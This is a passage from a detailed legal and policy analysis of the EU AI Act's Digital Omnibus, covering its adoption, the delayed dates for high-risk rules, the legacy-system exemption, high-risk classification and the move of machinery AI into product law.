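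Patriots for Europe, one of the right-wing groups, tried to have the agreement rejected but lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. At least 78 of the members who backed that motion did not later vote against the law. Parliament did not vote on the ECR's amendments because a majority had already backed the agreed text. Adopting any of them would have required returning to the Council, whose promise covered only the text it had approved.

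Nothing of substance appears to have changed between the May deal and the final law. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating document dated 8 May, already provided for the Commission to use delegated acts to switch off duplicated duties for products, in nearly the same words as recital 5 of the final law. The Council's press releases in May and June wrongly called these "implementing acts". The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act. The final title also names the Machinery Regulation among the laws amended, which the May document's title did not, but the negotiators had agreed to change the machinery rules on 7 May.

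The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June in Luxembourg, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. Ministers of any portfolio can approve a text without debate once the ambassadors have settled it. A parliamentary briefing mistakenly dates the Council's decision to 29 May, but the regulation gives 29 June. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July.

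EU regulations enter into force on the twentieth day after publication unless they set another date. For the Omnibus, that would have been 13 August, eleven days after the original high-risk rules were due to apply. Parliament and the Council cited urgency and shortened the period to three days, so the Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before those rules would have applied.

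## The new dates for high-risk AI

The Omnibus delays the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, such as the CV screener, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delays the rules for Annex I systems, such as AI in surgical robots, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Makers of Annex I products now have eight months longer to comply than providers of Annex III systems, rather than the original year.

The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the test for what counts as high-risk, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and most duties of providers and deployers. The Omnibus did not move the start date of 2 August 2026 for a few related duties elsewhere in the Act, such as reporting serious incidents under Article 73. These duties should have no effect yet, because they concern only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems do not apply.

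### The revised calendar

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, AI literacy and the eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose AI models; national authorities and penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties, including telling people they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
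| Marking of output by generative systems first sold before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models first sold before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation for each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
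| High-risk rules for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements for machinery, now to come through the machinery rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| AI in the EU's large IT systems for borders and justice | End of 2030 | Unchanged |

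The law firm Steptoe stressed in its summary that the Omnibus suspends none of the duties that already applied. A single company can therefore face several of these dates. EU banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). A bank's credit-scoring model does not have to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027, but the transparency rules for its website chatbot still took effect in August.

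### Movable dates or fixed ones

The Commission's draft, published in November 2025, proposed a delay that could end early. Once the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, the rules would apply to Annex III systems after six months and to Annex I systems after twelve. Without a decision, the rules would apply on final deadlines, which Parliament and the Council later made the fixed start dates.

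The Commission's design could therefore only have made the rules apply earlier. For Annex III systems, it would have done so only if the Commission had taken its decision before 2 June 2027. CEN and CENELEC intend to finish the standards at the end of 2026. Under the Commission's design, if they met that target and the Commission confirmed it on 15 January 2027, the rules would apply to the CV screener from 15 July 2027, four and a half months earlier than they now will. They would apply to the surgical robot from 15 January 2028, six and a half months earlier.

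Movable dates are attractive because they tie the delay to its cause, the lack of technical standards. Companies get the standards before they have to comply, and the public waits no longer than companies need. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's briefing, described the aim as preventing a gap in which companies must comply before the standards exist. The draft would have achieved this only in part, because its final deadlines applied whether or not the standards were ready.

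The draft also left a lot to the Commission's judgement. Its recitals listed harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines as measures that might count, but the text did not require any of them. The Commission could have started the countdown to the rules applying based on its own guidelines, while the standards were unfinished. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this a "moving target" for businesses. Six months is also a short time for a provider to test a system, write the documentation and complete a conformity assessment, especially if it has to find a notified body first.

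Parliament and the Council both worried that nobody would know when the rules would take effect, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament's committees rejected the Commission's mechanism for this reason, PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports. A fixed date lets a provider plan its budget and testing more than a year ahead. Companies also have no reason to lobby the Commission over whether the standards are good enough to start the countdown.

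Fixed dates look like the better choice, mainly because the public probably loses a few months of protection at most, and only if the standards arrive on time. CEN and CENELEC have already missed two deadlines for them.

### If the standards are late again

Neither design protects companies if the standards arrive after December 2027. The rules will start on the fixed date anyway, and providers will have to show compliance without them. The Commission could help by writing common specifications or publishing guidelines. Under Recital 40 of the Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission should have such support in place "in due time" and "avoid further delays". But a recital explains a law and creates no duty of its own, so a company could not use this one to postpone its obligations.

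Some guidance will come late even if the Commission meets its deadlines. It has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start, to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. When it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission was planning a dozen sets of guidelines on the Act. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the AI Office was still working on several of the most important in June 2026, including those on which systems are high-risk and which changes make an old system count as new.

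A second delay would require Parliament and the Council to adopt another regulation before 2 December 2027, because the Commission cannot order one itself. The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose a new delay by late March 2027. It should know by then whether CEN and CENELEC have met their latest target.

Critics think the first delay has made another more likely. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, argues that industry now has a clear signal that it can attack duties it dislikes before they apply. If companies expect another postponement, fewer may prepare, and the number of unprepared companies could then become an argument for postponing again.

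Finished standards would remove the strongest reason for a second delay, but there may still be calls for one. Raposo counts the Act's reliance on standards among its design flaws, which a new deadline doesn't fix. If she is right, many of the complaints from 2025 will return in 2027 even if every standard is finished.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) still exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, but its cut-off has moved with the start dates. The exemption now also covers every Annex III system that providers first sell in the 16 months between August 2026 and December 2027, so the delay could be permanent for those systems.

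Under Recital 39, the exemption covers a "type and model" of system. If the provider lawfully sold the first unit or put it into service before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting any additional requirements. The phrase "type and model" does not appear in Article 111(2) itself. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital cannot override it.

If a software company sells a new credit-scoring tool to a bank in Lisbon on 15 November 2027 and an unchanged copy to a bank in Vienna in March 2029, the high-risk rules apply to neither copy, even though the second sale comes more than a year after the rules start. The exemption also covers deployers, so the AI Act doesn't require either bank to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. If a competitor sells its first copy of a similar tool on 3 December 2027, the competitor and its customers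 have to follow the high-risk rules in full.

Loan applicants in Vienna still have some protection, because data protection law, anti-discrimination law and the AI Act's bans apply to both tools. But the exempt tool's provider does not have to meet the Act's requirements for bias testing, logging and human oversight.

Article 111(2) does not require the company to tell anyone that it is relying on the exemption. An Austrian authority that doubts the exemption applies may have to ask for sales records and the software's version history.

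### When a retrained model counts as new

Now suppose the company retrains the tool in early 2029 on recent loan data, without changing its purpose or the rest of the software. The tool keeps its exemption unless retraining counts as a significant change.

In the original Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's pages, *Recital 177* equates "significant change" with "substantial modification", and *Recital 128* explains the second term. A system counts as new, and needs a new conformity assessment, if its intended purpose changes or if another change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance.

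Under this test, redesigning the tool's menus would probably not end the exemption, but replacing the scoring model with a large language model that reads applicants' bank statements almost certainly would. Selling the tool for pricing health insurance probably would too, although Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design and the reference to purpose comes from the recitals.

Retraining is a harder case. It can change who gets a loan, and the Act has specific requirements on training data and bias, so there is a good argument that it may affect compliance. The company could answer that lenders update their models all the time and that its model still does the same job.

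Under the Act, changes that result from a system's continued learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them and assessed them in the original conformity assessment. But the exempt tool never had a conformity assessment, so the company would struggle to rely on this rule. It is also unclear how a change could affect the compliance of a system that never had to comply. The AI Office's guidelines may settle the question, but until they do, the company would be safest assuming that retraining ends the exemption for the new version.

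The phrase "type and model" raises a similar problem. If the company adjusts each copy to the buying bank's customers, the copies in Lisbon and Vienna may give the same applicant different scores. It isn't obvious whether they are still the same model.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that the Act has no clear test for deciding when two systems are the same. He describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month after a disease outbreak. The provider also adds new fairness constraints and a different kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The system's accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

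Ferrario would compare a system's purpose, its provider's commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and how well the system meets them. By his test, the new constraints and explanations would make the triage system a different one unless the provider had planned for them. His proposal has no legal force, but it would give authorities something to check in the provider's documents.

### Public authorities have until 2030

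The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The Omnibus kept this date but delayed the start of the rules, so providers and deployers of existing Annex III systems of this kind now have two years and eight months after the rules start to comply, instead of the original four years.

If the provider first sold the CV screener in 2025 for use by public hospitals, both the provider and those hospitals must meet the high-risk rules by August 2030. If the provider built it only for private clinics, those clinics can keep using it indefinitely. A provider that sells one product to both groups must make it comply by 2030 or stop offering it to public authorities, and may find it easier to update the product for everyone.

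The 31 December 2030 deadline applies to AI components of the EU's own large IT systems, such as its border-control databases. Some accounts wrongly give it as the deadline for public authorities.

### A reason to sell early

Several critics object that the exemption rewards companies for selling before the deadline. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, called it "a loophole" in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He thinks the incentive is strongest for the riskiest systems, because they have the most duties to avoid. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also told Soares that a large share of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply. EDRi makes the same objection to the final deal.

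Recital 39 makes it easy to sell early, because one lawful sale before the cut-off is enough. The credit-scoring company could sell its tool to a single small bank in November 2027 and then offer identical copies across the EU for years. The fixed dates also help companies sell in time, because every company has known the cut-off since the summer of 2026. Under the Commission's movable dates, a company might have had only six months' notice.

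Recital 177 of the 2024 Act, published on the European Commission's website, explains that the exemption was meant to provide legal certainty, give companies time to adapt and avoid disrupting organisations already using AI. Without the exemption, a bank might have to switch off a working credit-scoring tool on the day the rules began because its provider had not finished the paperwork. The original Act had already created the same incentive to sell early, ahead of August 2026.

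The exemption is also probably less valuable than it sounds. CERRE points out that AI systems change frequently, and a provider loses the exemption if it changes its system significantly. A credit-scoring tool trained on data from 2027, for example, will become less accurate as incomes, prices and interest rates change. Some banks may also prefer a tool that meets the Act's requirements. The 2030 deadline covers many of the most sensitive uses in Annex III, including policing, asylum decisions and public benefits, so the systems that stay exempt after that will mostly be in private hiring, credit, insurance and education.

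These limits make a large rush less likely, but they may also make a provider hesitate to correct bias it discovers in an exempt tool, because a large enough correction would bring the tool under the full rules. The people affected would then get neither the correction nor the Act's protection.

The warnings about a rush are predictions based on companies' incentives, and none of the critics Soares quotes names a company that plans to do this. Still, Parliament and the Council could have reduced the risk by giving systems for private users a final compliance date, as the Act already does for public authorities. That would not have forced anyone to switch off a working system in December 2027.

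## Which systems count as high-risk

The new dates matter only to companies whose systems the Act classes as high-risk. For AI in products, the Omnibus changed the test for high-risk status by adding rules on what counts as a safety component. For Annex III systems, it kept the wording of the exemption in Article 6(3), but under the Commission's draft guidelines the exemption would be narrower than many companies expected.

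### The old and new definitions of a safety component

Under Article 6(1), an AI component of a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The 2024 Act did not explain the term "safety function". Recital 7 of the Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives this omission as the reason for the change. As a result of it, providers could not tell whether their systems were high-risk, and the high-risk class might have grown beyond what the risks justified.

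| | 2024 text | Since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Components with a safety function | Included, with no definition of "safety function" | Included if their intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property |
| Components whose failure endangers people's health and safety | Included | Included, and Article 6(1b) repeats the point |
| Components whose failure endangers only property | Included | Included in the definition, but missing from Article 6(1b) |
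| Components used solely for convenience, optimisation and similar non-safety purposes | No specific rule | Excluded by Article 6(1a), unless their failure would endanger health and safety |
| Products that need outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety | No specific rule | Excluded by Article 6(1c) |

The new definition keeps every word of the old one and adds an explanation of "safety function". This narrows it less than the dispute over product rules might suggest, because a component still qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure endangers people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published twelve days after the May deal, still quoted the old definition but gave "safety function" the same meaning.

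Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Software that sends lifts to the busiest floors is normally excluded, but not if it also checks whether someone is caught in the doors. Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

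These two paragraphs apply throughout the Act, so they also affect the Annex III entry on critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in areas such as water supply. A water company's software that runs pumps when electricity is cheap counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people's health, for example by letting contaminated water into the supply.

Some products need an outside assessment only because they might interfere with other radio equipment, which is unrelated to whether they could injure anyone. Article 6(1c) exempts their AI from being classed as high-risk under Article 6(1).

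This may exclude more systems than it appears to. The European Commission notes that the Radio Equipment Directive lets manufacturers assess the safety of their own products without using harmonised standards or a notified body. Suppose the failure of an AI-controlled smart lock could trap people inside during a fire. The AI would then be a safety component. But if that directive is the only listed law covering the lock, any compulsory outside assessment would probably be for reasons other than safety, and the AI would not be high-risk.

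The new paragraph mentions only health and safety, while the Commission's draft had also treated fundamental rights as relevant. A product that needs outside assessment only because of privacy risks would therefore fall outside the class under the final law.

### Products that manufacturers can assess themselves

Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. It isn't obvious whether these laws "require" a third-party assessment under Article 6(1), but the European Commission thinks they do. Otherwise, if two manufacturers put the same AI in the same toy, only the one that chose a notified body would have a high-risk system. The same interpretation appears in a recital of the EU's 2025 toy safety regulation.

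The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this broad reading covers more products than businesses may have assumed. But the Omnibus supports the Commission's reading. Recital 20 refers to products that contain high-risk AI and whose makers can still choose a procedure based on standards. That would make little sense if having the choice meant the AI was not high-risk.

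High-risk systems therefore do not always need assessment by a notified body. Under the amended Article 43(3), a toymaker can keep assessing its own product if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but most of those standards don't exist yet.

### Three hard cases

In its draft, the European Commission counts detecting worn parts as a safety function where a missed repair could injure someone. A model sold to detect failing lift brakes before they cause an accident is therefore a safety component, but one that only predicts when the lift's lights and display panels will need replacing is not.

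The difficult case is a model that monitors the brakes but that the company advertises only as a way to reduce repair bills. It has no stated safety purpose, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on what happens when it fails. A missed warning may make little difference if engineers still inspect the brakes on a fixed schedule, but it could leave people riding in a lift with worn brakes if the building's owner has replaced those inspections with the model's predictions. Supplying the model as a remote service would not change this, because the Commission applies Article 6(1) to add-ons and remote services as well as built-in software.

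A toy's voice assistant is harder to classify. The draft covers only an easy case, a connected toy that recommends music, which the Commission puts outside the definition. An assistant that holds open conversations with a child has no safety function either, but it can fail more seriously, for example by encouraging the child to swallow something or hurt themselves. The Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health, but it requires the danger to be more than theoretical. An assistant that only plays stories on request would probably fall outside the definition, but one built on a large language model could well fall within it, and its maker would need test evidence to argue otherwise.

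The third case is an AI system that adjusts a gas boiler to burn less fuel. Saving energy is performance optimisation, so Article 6(1a) appears to exclude the system. But if a malfunction could make the boiler overheat and cause a fire, Article 6(1b) includes it anyway. The Commission gives a very similar example of a combustion optimiser whose failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. Software that learns when a household wants its heating on is outside the definition if its failure leads only to a cold house or a higher bill.

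If the boiler also has a separate mechanical cut-out that shuts off the burner at a safe temperature whatever the AI does, the manufacturer can argue that a failure of the AI alone would not endanger anyone. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep simple, independent safety devices. The draft does not specify how reliable the cut-out must be, or whether the manufacturer must consider the AI and the cut-out failing at once.

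### Where purpose and failure pull apart

The definition contains two separate tests. The provider largely controls the result of the purpose test, because it writes the instructions, technical documentation and advertising that establish what the system is for. It has less control over the failure test, which depends on how the product is built and what happens when the AI fails, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by describing a dangerous system as a comfort feature.

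The tests can also give conflicting results in the other direction. A boiler maker might add an AI system that listens for early signs of a gas leak, while keeping the ordinary certified gas detector. If the AI fails, the household still has the detector. But the AI's purpose is to prevent harm, so it is a safety component, and the boiler maker takes on high-risk duties that a competitor can avoid by leaving the feature out. This makes some sense because people may come to rely on the new warning and ignore the old one, but it could discourage some manufacturers from adding extra protection.

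Risks to property are harder to classify, probably because of a drafting mistake. Suppose heating software fails in winter, and the pipes freeze and flood an empty house. Under Article 3(14), software is a safety component if its failure endangers property. But Article 6(1a) excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or convenience, and Article 6(1b) restores only systems that endanger health and safety. The heating software is probably excluded, because Article 6(1a) is more specific than the definition. However, an authority could argue that preventing a flood is a safety matter, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

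### How the Commission would classify Annex III systems

The Act required the Commission to publish classification guidelines by February 2026. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that it missed that deadline. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission extended it to 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. It had apparently not published one by early December.

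The May draft will need changes even if the Commission rejects every comment. It uses the old definition of a safety component, does not cover Article 6(1a) to (1c), and gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 for systems already on the market. Some of its examples also concern machinery, which the Omnibus has since moved to Section B.

The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that disagrees will need to document its reasons carefully.

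For Annex III, the European Commission starts with the system's intended purpose. A provider has to check everything it has published about the system, including instructions, terms of service and sales material, for uses on the Annex III list. It considers the exemption in Article 6(3) only after this check.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people can use them for almost anything. Under the draft, they are not, but they can become high-risk if the provider presents them as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

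Business groups object that the draft guidelines leave too much legal uncertainty and could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). They have a reasonable legal point, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The Commission would partly infer that intention from what customers could foreseeably do with the product, even though the Act has a separate concept of foreseeable misuse.

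But a strict reading would let a provider benefit from staying vague. It could sell a chatbot for "every task in your office", knowing that personnel departments will use it to rank applicants, and leave its customers with the legal consequences. Under the draft, providers can avoid the high-risk duties by clearly excluding high-risk uses and keeping their marketing consistent with that exclusion. A hospital that ignored such an exclusion would take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original provider would not have to help the hospital comply if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, an exception in the same article that the Omnibus kept.

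The Commission also looks at connected systems as a whole. A company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a credit-scoring tool into several harmless-looking modules if their combined output influences who gets a loan. The same applies to AI agents that work together. The law firm Freshfields says the exception covers only components that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

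### Examples on either side of the line

The Annex III part of the draft is more than 140 pages long, and much of it consists of examples. The most useful examples are pairs of similar systems that the European Commission would classify differently.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at borders | A gate that also compares travellers' faces with a criminal database | A gate that only compares each face with the photo in the passport |
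| Searching CCTV recordings | Finding a fugitive by matching their walk to a stored profile | Following someone by their red scarf |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from facial expressions or typing rhythm | Inferring the tone of an article from its words |
| Credit scoring | Assessing a person who wants a personal loan | Assessing a company from its financial statements |
| Visa applications | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the official | Sorting documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates |

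These distinctions mostly follow the wording of Annex III. For example, searching for a red scarf uses no biometric data, so it cannot be biometric identification. But the difference may matter little to the person being followed, because police could track them across a city by their clothes without the system becoming high-risk under the biometrics entry. Data protection law would still apply.

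The credit example leaves a similar gap. The Commission would exclude a company loan even when the lender assesses the creditworthiness of the owner who backs it, because the company is the main beneficiary. But the owner may have to repay the loan if the business fails, so a biased assessment could harm them much as it would harm someone applying for a personal loan.

AI systems that private firms use for related work can also fall outside the law enforcement category. If an accounting firm uses AI to detect money laundering, the system is outside the category because the firm acts on its own behalf, even when the law requires those checks. If the police delegated a listed task to the firm, the system it used for that task would fall within the category.

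### When an Annex III system is exempt

Article 6(3) can exempt Annex III systems, but not Annex I systems. It sets four conditions, each covering a limited task. The European Commission says a system needs to meet only one of them, and the provider does not have to separately assess whether the system is risky. But the Commission interprets each condition narrowly because the exemption removes protections for fundamental rights. The system must also not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

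A *narrow procedural task* can include sorting school applications by the year group the child would enter, or finding incomplete forms for staff to return, but not scoring or ranking the applications.

A system that *improves completed human work* can clarify a text or find contradictions in it, but cannot propose a substantially different decision or change the rights or finances of the person concerned.

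A system used for *detecting patterns in past decisions* can have a somewhat larger role. A benefits office could use AI to find cases where officials departed from their usual practice, and an official could then reconsider those cases. The original assessment must be complete before the office uses the AI, and the official must review all the relevant evidence instead of just accepting the AI's finding.

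*Preparatory work* can include finding the laws and internal guidance that apply to a type of benefit claim. Once the system recommends what to do with a particular claim, its work is no longer preparatory.

Suppose a company sells software that copies figures from bank statements into a spreadsheet for a loan officer. That is probably a narrow procedural task. If a bank connects the software to a credit-scoring model and the figures help determine the score, the Commission would treat the two as one high-risk system. The company may therefore need to know how its customers will use the software before claiming the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

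Systems that profile people also cannot use the exemption. Predicting someone's reliability, health or performance at work counts as profiling, but simply grouping people by age or height may not. This rule excludes a large share of Annex III uses, because many of them exist to evaluate people. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class either. Under the Commission's general rule, human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so a credit-scoring tool remains high-risk even if a loan officer makes every final decision and can freely reject the score. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for AI, summarises the draft more narrowly, as saying that a system stays high-risk if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output.

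The reviewer's role can still help to show that the AI's task is limited, for example because a person has already finished the assessment and the AI only checks the wording. But the provider has to show what the AI does, and cannot rely on an instruction that someone must approve the result. The rule is sensible because people often accept a computer's recommendation, and an outsider would struggle to check how often a bank's staff disagree with it. The Act also already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight meant a system no longer counted as high-risk.

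### The dispute over registration

Under the original Act, providers that claimed the exemption had to document their reasoning and register the system. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have kept the documentation requirement but dropped the registration requirement.

The Commission argued that a system posing no significant risk should not need the same paperwork as a high-risk one. But by its own estimate, ending registration would have saved each affected company only about €100, and the public would have lost its main way of finding out which providers had exempted themselves. An authority could still have asked for a provider's reasoning, but only if it already knew that the system existed.

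Parliament and the Council kept registration but reduced the information that providers must submit. Recital 22 of the Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The provider must write down its full reasoning before selling the system, but only has to show it to an authority on request. The European Commission wants this document to explain which Annex III use the system falls under, which condition exempts it, and why the system does not profile anyone. The Commission also encourages deployers to check the database before they buy.

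This compromise keeps most of the benefit of registration at very low cost, but the database is useful only if someone checks it. Authorities can reclassify a system, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

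The database will also miss some disputed systems, because a provider registers a system only if it accepts that the system falls under Annex III, whether or not it then claims the exemption. The company that sells the bank-statement software could instead argue that copying figures is not credit scoring, and leave the software unregistered. If the company is wrong, the software should have been registered, but the database will not show the omission.

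## Machinery and other products covered by two sets of rules

A high-risk AI system in a lift or a toy must comply with both the AI Act and the law on lifts or toys. Manufacturers complain that this is double regulation. The May deal addressed that complaint more fully for machinery than for products covered by the eleven laws that remain in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

### One robot under two laws

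Suppose a company makes a robot arm that works beside people on an assembly line. A camera films the area around the arm, and a machine-learning model stops the arm when someone comes too close.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is the main law on the robot's safety. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The company must identify how the robot could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be, and remove or reduce the hazards. If the robot's software will keep changing as it learns, the company must also assess the foreseeable hazards of those changes.

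According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories of product must undergo an outside assessment. Two of them cover machine learning that performs a safety function, either as a separate component or built into a machine. industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, complains that the 2023 negotiations reduced the compulsory categories from 25 to six. But the negotiators kept the outside assessment for AI and gave makers of chainsaws and circular saws a wider choice of procedure.

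The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to the same robot from 2 August 2027, just over six months after the Machinery Regulation.

| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | All the robot's hazards, including those from software that changes as it learns | The AI system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Detecting people reliably | A general duty to remove or reduce hazards | Specific duties on accuracy, robustness and training data |
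| Outside check | A notified body examines the machine-learning safety function | The AI requirements become part of that examination |
| Documents | Technical documentation, instructions and a declaration of conformity | The same types of document, with more detail about the AI |
| After sale | Authorities can order the maker to fix or recall a dangerous product | The maker must also monitor the system and report serious incidents |

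The two laws overlap most in risk assessment and paperwork. They also define "safety component" differently. The Machinery Regulation's definition covers only parts sold separately, so the robot's built-in model is a safety component only under the AI Act.

### How much the two laws really duplicate

VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, argued that the AI Act was delaying the use of industrial AI and imposing "burdensome double regulation" when machine safety was already strictly regulated (plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*). The complaint has some merit, because under the original timetable a small robot maker would have had to learn two new sets of rules within a year, probably without finished standards for the AI Act.

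However, the AI Act already let manufacturers combine much of the work. They could add AI risks to their existing risk assessment and quality management system, and have the AI checked as part of the ordinary product assessment. The federation industriAll Europe argued that this made the move unnecessary in *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter to Parliament's negotiator Arba Kokalari. It also asked her for concrete evidence that the burden on machinery makers was disproportionate.

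EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, explains that a manufacturer will in principle no longer need separate assessments of an AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. This helps a company that makes both, but the saving is smaller than it sounds because the Act had already included its requirements in the product assessment.

The counter-argument is that the AI Act deals with risks that product law does not specifically address. In recital 37 of the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, and conclude that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. Yet in recital 42 they justify moving machinery by saying that the two laws "might lead to overlaps".

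Both statements are partly right. The two laws overlap more in the accidents they aim to prevent than in the work they require. Engineers understand well how a light curtain, which stops a machine when something interrupts a beam, can fail. The robot's model, by contrast, might detect standing workers almost perfectly but miss someone kneeling to pick up a tool, because its training images included few people in that position. The Machinery Regulation's general duty to reduce hazards already covers this danger, but the AI Act also requires the company to examine whether its training data is representative, so an inspector has something specific to check before anyone is hurt.

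### What happens to machinery

The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B. The Act's own high-risk requirements no longer apply to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. The provisions that still apply are mainly the classification test in Article 6(1), a framework for real-world testing, and the final articles on changes to other laws, transitional periods and reviews.

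This covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). If the robot maker also sold software that ranked assembly workers by performance, that software would still be an Annex III system, and the Act would apply to it directly from December 2027.

In place of the Act's requirements, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the health and safety rules for designing and building machines. The new requirements must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other Annex I products.

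This obligation is firmer than the one for most of Section B. When the Commission writes rules for cars or trains, it only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, and the Act sets no date for doing so.

Calling machinery "exempt" is therefore only partly right. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the legal text, describes the protection as moved, not dropped. That will be accurate once the delegated acts apply, if they are strong enough.

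Ståhl and Romani (2026) are less confident. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), they describe a forklift whose emergency brake does not engage because its AI fails to recognise a worker. Nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. They object that machinery safeguards are unsettled until August 2028.

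But makers of lifts and toys have no high-risk duties under the AI Act before that date either, so the general delay causes the gap until then, not the decision to move machinery. Ståhl and Romani also understate what machinery law will require in the meantime. From January 2027, an outside body must assess machine learning that performs safety functions. CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* reports that the ETUC itself defended that requirement, and the regulation's new cybersecurity rules, against industry associations that wanted to postpone them. The associations' requests for delay are hard to reconcile with the claim that machinery law already deals with AI.

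### If the new machinery rules are late or weak

The larger risk begins in August 2028, because the AI Act's requirements do not come back into force for machinery if the Commission misses the deadline. The robot maker would then have to follow only the existing machinery rules, while a lift maker would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

The robot maker could still follow the AI Act's harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, companies that do so are presumed to meet the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation until machinery law has its own AI standards. But as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can only explain how to meet duties that the law already imposes.

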